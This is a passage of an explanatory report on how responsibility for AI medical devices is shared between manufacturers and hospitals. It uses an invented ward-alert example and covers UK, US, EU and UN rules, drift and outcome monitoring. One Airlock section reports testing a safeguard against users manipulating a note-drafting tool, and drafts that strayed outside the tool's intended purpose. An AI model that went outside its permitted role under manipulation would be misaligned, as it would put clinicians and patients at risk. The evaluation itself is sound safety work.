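| Alerts go unseen for too long at night | Hospital, if it keeps logs | Hospital, through staffing, or manufacturer, through the design of the alert |
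| An update will change the record system's message format | Record-system vendor | Vendor and manufacturer |
| The same failure has happened at another hospital | Manufacturer, if hospitals report it | Manufacturer |
| Nurses confirm being at the bedside from the corridor | Nurses | Hospital and manufacturer |

### The case for keeping responsibility with the manufacturer

If 200 hospitals use the ward alert, the manufacturer can protect patients at all of them with one design change, routing alerts by bed. Otherwise, each hospital must write a transfer procedure and train its nurses to follow it. The manufacturer also knows the model best and is the only party in a position to hear about failures from every customer. A regulator can inspect one company far more easily than 200 hospitals.

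Incentives support the same conclusion. The manufacturer can tell nurses not to clear alerts for transferred patients by adding a sentence to the manual, while redesigning the button might take months. If the hospital takes the blame when a nurse forgets, the manufacturer will be tempted to rely on the manual.

### The case for sharing it

A duty to manage risk protects patients only if whoever holds it can carry it out. A manufacturer cannot hire a hospital's nurses, rewrite its escalation procedure or find out that its paging system is slow on one floor. At the Oxford hospital that used Paige Prostate, the risk of matching results to the wrong patient came partly from the hospital's privacy requirement. A manufacturer that was responsible for all such arrangements might sell only to the best-equipped hospitals, or demand control over how their wards work.

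The argument about incentives also applies to hospitals. If the manufacturer were liable for every late response, hospital managers would have less reason to worry about cutting a nurse from the night shift.

A sensible division would require the manufacturer to remove a risk by design wherever it reasonably can, even if a hospital procedure could manage the same risk. The hospital would be responsible for matters that design cannot settle, such as staffing. Responsibility for some risks would still be open to dispute. For example, if an outdated assignment list creates a risk, the hospital could update the list sooner, or the manufacturer could stop relying on it.

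### England's two clinical safety standards

The National Health Service in England already divides risk management between two standards. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy them (Shahidipour, 2026, *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*). The manufacturer assesses the risks its product poses to patients. The hospital then assesses the risks of using the product in its own setting, including changes to workflow, training and connections with other systems. A clinical safety officer oversees the work.

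The standards also require the manufacturer to share information about risk. A manufacturer can keep its ISO 14971 risk file confidential, as long as it discloses the residual risks. Under DCB0129, it must give the hospital a clinical safety case report that describes the risks, the controls built into the product and any controls transferred to the hospital. For the ward alert, a transferred control might be that nurses measure every patient on a fixed schedule. Under DCB0160, the hospital would have to decide whether its night staff can keep to that schedule and how it would detect lapses.

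Shahidipour notes that the standards cover medical software that is part of a health IT system, such as a drug-interaction checker in a prescribing system, but not standalone medical software. A ward alert that runs inside the hospital's record system would be covered, but a version with its own server and screen might not be, even though it could just as easily alert the wrong nurse.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018. This is a weaker duty than NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* suggests when it calls the standards legally required. Parliament has now created a duty to comply with such standards and extended it to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises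 the two standards. A consultation on the revision closed in September 2026.

NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers in 2025. All the groups wanted to keep the standards mandatory, and they concluded that no other existing standard could replace them. They also found gaps in how the standards cover AI, interactions between complex systems, and monitoring after installation. Under the standards, hospitals in England have a duty that comes close to system-level risk management, but the groups considered the current means of enforcing compliance insufficient. They wanted clearer consequences for non-compliance and closer links with hospital inspections.

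### The National Commission's recommendations

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's device regulator, set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. A year later the Commission published 44 recommendations. According to MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), the Commission's central conclusion was that regulation must become more "proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide".

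HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* gives the fullest account of who should do what, with distinct duties for manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. A contract between manufacturer and hospital would list the risk controls and regulatory commitments of both, so that front-line staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Hospitals would get a toolbox for judging whether they are ready to deploy a product. They would share their methods and risk controls, and in return could consult a collection of what others had done.

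The Commission separately recommends staged authorisation, in which a new model would enter use under close supervision and be given wider permission as evidence accumulates. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates that British learner drivers display. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring of devices in use, public access to safety information about each device, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including fines for manufacturers.

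Many people in the field share the Commission's dissatisfaction with the present rules. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 respondents to a call for evidence disagreed that the current framework ensures safety and performance. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure may overstate how common this view is.

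The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance has not yet changed anyone's legal duties. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the next steps as draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026, a consultation on classification in 2027, and a timetable for all the recommendations by spring 2027. On staged authorisation, the government has promised only to explore new pathways.

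### Change plans in the United States

American device law puts most duties on the manufacturer. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but the FDA does not require them to write a safety case before installing the device. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance covering the whole life of AI-enabled devices. It recommends that manufacturers explain where the device fits into clinical work and how they will monitor its performance after sale.

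In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA a way to approve future changes in advance, and the agency published final guidance on using it for AI two years later. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. A plan has three parts, shown here with invented entries for the ward alert.

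| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Retrain the model once a year on new patient records, with the same inputs and intended use |
| Protocol for making them | Test each version on records from hospitals that supplied no training data; release it only if it flags at least 85% of deteriorating patients, and no fewer of those on beta-blockers than before |
| Assessment of their impact | A new version may shift scores, so that the hospital's old threshold produces more alerts |

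Such a plan makes it easier to keep a model up to date, and the impact assessment can cover effects on the ward. But the tests the plan specifies are mostly component tests. An updated model could pass them all and still double the number of alerts on a busy ward. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they will tell users about an update, but it has no power to make the hospital review its threshold before the update goes live. The manufacturer could enforce this by keeping the old version running until someone at the hospital confirms that the review is done.

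Change plans are not yet a formal part of the UK framework, and manufacturers struggle to tell which changes are significant enough to need reassessment, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). The US and the UK are also still working out how to regulate generative AI. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that officials from both countries discussed this at a conference in Boston in October.

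### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will add duties for high-risk AI, which generally includes medical devices that contain AI and need an independent assessment before sale. Article 9 requires the provider, normally the manufacturer, to run a risk management process throughout the product's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take account of data collected after sale. It must also consider the knowledge and training that deployers are likely to have.

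Article 9 limits this duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying adequate technical information. The manufacturer of the ward alert would have to deal with the misleading "acknowledge" button but not with a shortage of night nurses, except perhaps by stating how many nurses the product needs.

Article 26 separately requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, report serious incidents, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties would give a manufacturer much of the information it lacks today. Unlike DCB0160, they do not require a hospital to analyse how the product interacts with its other equipment and procedures.

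These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, had postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the act lists directly, such as software for screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

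In the meantime, device law still requires manufacturers to manage risks and monitor their products after sale. The AI Act lets them combine the risk management required by Article 9 with the process they run under other EU law, so a device maker should not need two risk files. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed reducing the overlap by moving medical devices to the part of the act that covers products such as cars and aircraft, where most of the high-risk duties apply only through the product's own legislation.

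A hospital that builds its own model takes on much of the manufacturer's role. EU device law lets it use the device without the usual certification if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at the same level and the hospital does not pass the device to another organisation. The hospital must still document the design and review experience from clinical use. Because one organisation controls both the model and the ward, this arrangement removes the split in knowledge behind the evening transfer. However, no outside customer or certification body checks the hospital's work.

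### The UN rules on automated driving

Road-vehicle regulators have gone further in examining the organisation behind a product. UN Regulation No. 157, which entered into force in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver's continuous attention. Besides passing tests and documenting the system's design, the manufacturer must show that it has a working safety management system, which is the set of processes an organisation uses to find and control risks during design, production and use.

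Approval authorities check that these processes exist and that the manufacturer follows them. The manufacturer must carry out regular independent audits of its processes, make suitable arrangements with its suppliers, and monitor incidents after sale. It must also be able to correct safety problems discovered on the road and report critical incidents to the authority.

In the Uber case, a check of this kind could have raised questions about the decision to cut the crew from two people to one, which no test of the car's sensors would examine. But approving an organisation's processes provides weaker evidence than a good record on the road, because a company can document a process carefully and still ignore its findings.

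The comparison with a hospital is limited because a car's manufacturer supplies most of the safety-critical parts together, while the ward alert relies on networks, records and staff that belong to other organisations. A rule that applied only to the manufacturer's organisation would leave out those parts of the system. Commercial aviation is a closer model in this respect because airlines, which operate aircraft but do not build them, must run their own safety management systems.

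### How much can be settled before release

Before release, a manufacturer can prove that the timer never stops early, measure the model's accuracy on past records, and watch nurses use the screen in a simulation. Results from the AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA works with developers to test how regulation applies to their products, show the limits of this evidence.

The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, including TORTUS, which listens to a consultation and drafts clinical notes. Its developers tested two safeguards, first in a controlled environment and then in real-world conditions. A filter that removes invented content worked well in both. The other safeguard, designed to stop users from manipulating the software, kept TORTUS within its permitted role much more often in the controlled tests but had no significant effect in real use, because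 users were not trying to manipulate it.

The MHRA concludes that developers may prepare for conditions that rarely occur and miss variation that does occur. It also reports that about 39% of real-world notes contained material outside the product's intended purpose without guardrails, and 20% still did with them. That drop is hard to reconcile with the finding that the second safeguard made no difference, unless other guardrails caused it.

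Human review also changes after release. TORTUS achieved a precision of 0.989 in use, so roughly one item in 90 was wrong. Workshop participants expected clinicians to check less carefully as they got used to reliable output, and the MHRA concluded that regulators should not treat human oversight as a fixed control. It suggests monitoring indirect signs, such as how long clinicians spend on each review and how much they edit. These signs must be interpreted carefully, because a short review may also mean the draft was good.

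Staged authorisation can provide evidence that tests cannot. The ward alert might begin on four wards, with a fixed measurement schedule and a researcher who checks every missed deterioration. The manufacturer could extend it to more wards only after three months in which staff saw enough alerts in time.

The first hospitals may not be typical, because under the Commission's proposal manufacturers would work with providers that can show they are ready for AI. Suppose staff at these hospitals see 90% of alerts in time, while staff at an average hospital see 55%. With the same model and the same quality of response, the alert would help 64.8% of deteriorating patients at the AI-ready hospitals but only 39.6% at the average one, below the manufacturer's 45% minimum for release. The last stage before full authorisation should therefore include some hospitals with older equipment and fewer staff.

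### How a model drifts

Model drift can happen without any change to the software. Suppose a model detects 92% of deteriorating patients who don't take beta-blockers but only 60% of those who do. If beta-blocker users make up 10% of deteriorating patients, the model detects 88.8% overall. If the hospital opens a heart unit and their share rises to 30%, overall detection falls to 82.4%, even though the detection rate within each group hasn't changed.

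In that example the mix of patients changed, but drift can also occur when the same measurements come to mean something different. If nurses begin giving oxygen earlier, a patient's oxygen level may look normal while their lungs are getting worse. The model was trained on patients who received oxygen later, so it gives a falsely low score. A monitor that only compares incoming measurements with the training data could miss this, because each measurement still looks ordinary.

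Developers in the Airlock told the MHRA that when a product is built on another company's language model, the model can change what the product does in ways that are hard to trace to any particular update. British rules on monitoring after sale, which a 2024 amendment strengthened, still treat changes in performance as distinct, detectable events.

It is unclear how often models drift badly enough to hurt patients. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, told the MHRA that performance can change once a system is in routine use. He gave no figures in the statement, and his company sells monitoring.

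### Changes around an unchanged model

A hospital can make the product less safe without changing the model. If it cuts one nurse from the night shift and the share of alerts seen in time falls from 70% to 55%, the share of deteriorating patients helped by the alert falls from 50.4% to 39.6%. The model still detects 90% of these patients, so a monthly accuracy report would not show the drop.

The table compares monitors that watch the model's inputs, its accuracy and what happens to patients.

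| Change | Inputs | Accuracy | Patients who get timely help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory installs an analyser that reads slightly high | Probably noticed | Noticed if scores get worse | Noticed if patients go without help |
| The hospital cuts a night nurse | Noticed only if nurses take fewer measurements | Missed | Noticed |
| A new procedure makes it optional to respond to alerts | Missed | Missed | Noticed |
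| New phones play a quieter alert tone | Missed | Missed | Noticed |

A new scanner can cause the same problem for imaging software as the new analyser does here. An input monitor is still worth having because it can detect the analyser's error within days, while an outcome monitor can't detect it until enough patients have been harmed or missed out on help. The hospital can act even sooner on a planned change, such as having one fewer nurse on the ward, because it knows about the change without a statistical test and can review the safety case beforehand.

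### What an outcome monitor would need

An outcome monitor for the ward would track the share of deteriorating patients who get help in time. Hospitals rarely have this figure, because alert logs contain only the patients the software flagged.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| A definition of deterioration that does not depend on the alert | Otherwise, patients whom the model missed do not count |
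| Times of the measurement, the alert, the nurse's arrival and treatment | Investigators can then see where the delay arose |
| The software version, threshold and staffing at the time | A rise in delays may follow a change in any of them |
| Figures from before the product arrived | The hospital can tell whether patients are better off than without it |
| A limit set in advance, and a named person who can switch the product off | Otherwise, people may explain away a bad result |

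The definition is difficult because a successful alert changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Suppose 100 patients get high scores and would collapse without help, and nurses treat 40 of them in time. If the hospital counts only collapses, it will record 60 correct alerts and 40 apparent false alarms. The model will appear less accurate as nurses prevent more collapses, and a manufacturer that retrained it on this record would train it to give lower scores to patients with symptoms like those of the 40. Counting urgent treatment as well as collapse reduces the problem, but some of that treatment may have been a response to a false alarm.

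Small numbers also make problems hard to detect. Suppose 40 patients deteriorate on the monitored wards each month, 5% normally get no timely help, and the hospital investigates whenever five or more are missed in a month. At the normal rate, it would investigate needlessly about once every 20 months. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the hospital would have only a 37% chance of noticing in any one month, or about 75% over three months. Over those three months, about six extra patients would have gone without timely help.

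Combining data from ten such hospitals makes it much easier to find a fault that affects all of them. With an alarm limit of 30 missed patients among 400, the manufacturer would detect a doubling of the miss rate at all ten hospitals within a month about 96% of the time, with a false alarm in about one month in 50. But if the rate doubled at only one hospital, the expected total would rise from 20 to 22, too small a change to notice. The manufacturer therefore needs the combined data to find faults in its product, and each hospital needs to watch its own figures for local problems.

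The limit should also reflect how much harm a change would do. Throughout the Airlock's second phase, the MHRA found that statistical significance differs from clinical importance. With enough data, a manufacturer could detect a fall in accuracy too small to matter, while a serious decline in a product used on few patients might never reach statistical significance. Two of the Airlock's projects examined this difficulty, one in software that detects rare genetic eye diseases and the other in software that assesses skin lesions. The skin lesion project considered using data from other countries to check performance across different skin tones.

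### Whether sharing responsibility leaves nobody responsible

Critics of shared responsibility worry that each party will assume another is handling a problem, as the surgical nurse did. The analysis at the Department of Veterans Affairs supports this concern, since nobody there had a formal duty to check that a rule still worked. After an accident, the manufacturer can blame the hospital's procedures and the hospital can blame the software.

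The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that a group of senior English lawyers has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. The software therefore cannot be held legally responsible for harm. A person or an organisation will have to answer for it, but AI's lack of legal personality does not determine which one.

The worry is justified when two parties share a single duty, but much less so when each duty has one owner, who must show the other party evidence of meeting it. A contract for the ward alert could assign duties this way.

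| Constraint | Owner | Evidence for the other party | If the owner does not meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The timer runs until a clinician reaches the bedside | Manufacturer | Test results for every version | The hospital keeps the previous version |
| Nurses measure every patient on schedule | Hospital | Weekly share of overdue measurements | The software hides old scores |
| The threshold suits the current model | Hospital, after notice from the manufacturer | A signed review before each update | The update does not go live |

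Someone should also check that each owner can do the job. The owner has to meet Dobbe's conditions for a controller, which include knowing the state of what it controls. A contract may make a hospital responsible for keeping its threshold suitable, but the hospital cannot do this if the manufacturer does not tell it about updates.

Contracts have other weaknesses. A large supplier may push duties onto a small hospital with no bargaining power. A regulator could address this by setting minimum duties that no contract can transfer, including the duty to fix a known design fault. The record-system vendor may not be a party to the contract, even though a change to its message format can stop the alerts. A contract between two organisations may also do little for an injured patient. HTN reports that the Commission wants health authorities to ensure that patients can get redress when AI contributes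 to poor care.

For some products, the hospital has no device manufacturer to share the duties with. The MHRA does not regulate software as a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises consultations, and advises users to consider for themselves what they need for safe deployment. A summary that omits an allergy can still harm a patient, and the hospital may be the only organisation with a duty to look for that risk.

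### Whether small deployers can do the analysis

Many hospitals lack the specialists this work needs. A small community hospital may have one safety officer for all its software. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that supported the Commission's research, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI safely.

Hospitals can share much of the analysis. Suppose a full assessment of the ward alert takes 60 working days, 45 of them on matters that are the same everywhere, such as the model, the screen and common errors in use. If 200 hospitals each did the full assessment, it would take 12,000 days in total. If the manufacturer did the common part once and each hospital did the remaining 15 days, it would take 3,045. The Commission's readiness toolbox and shared collection of risk controls could reduce work in this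 way, but only if hospitals describe their failures as well as their successes.

Monitoring can be shared too. In the Airlock, NHS England explored whether its Federated Data Platform, which combines data from different hospital systems, could track the performance of software that summarises patients' discharge records. A national service like this could calculate each hospital's figures, so that each hospital would not need to employ its own statistician.

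The remaining 15 days are the hardest to hand over. A regional safety officer could visit several hospitals, simulate transfers and check the connections, but would need someone on each ward to explain when the assignment list changes and what nurses do when the phones fail. A shared template can also encourage people to copy answers. If "alerts arrive within a minute" is already filled in, a busy manager may sign the template without testing the phones in the side rooms.

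A hospital that cannot manage even this local check should wait, or use a simpler version of the product that depends less on the hospital's procedures. But waiting means going without the early warning, and a small hospital with one doctor on duty at night may benefit from it more than a large one with a full team. A health service that wants the alert used there may therefore have to pay for the safety work as well as the software.
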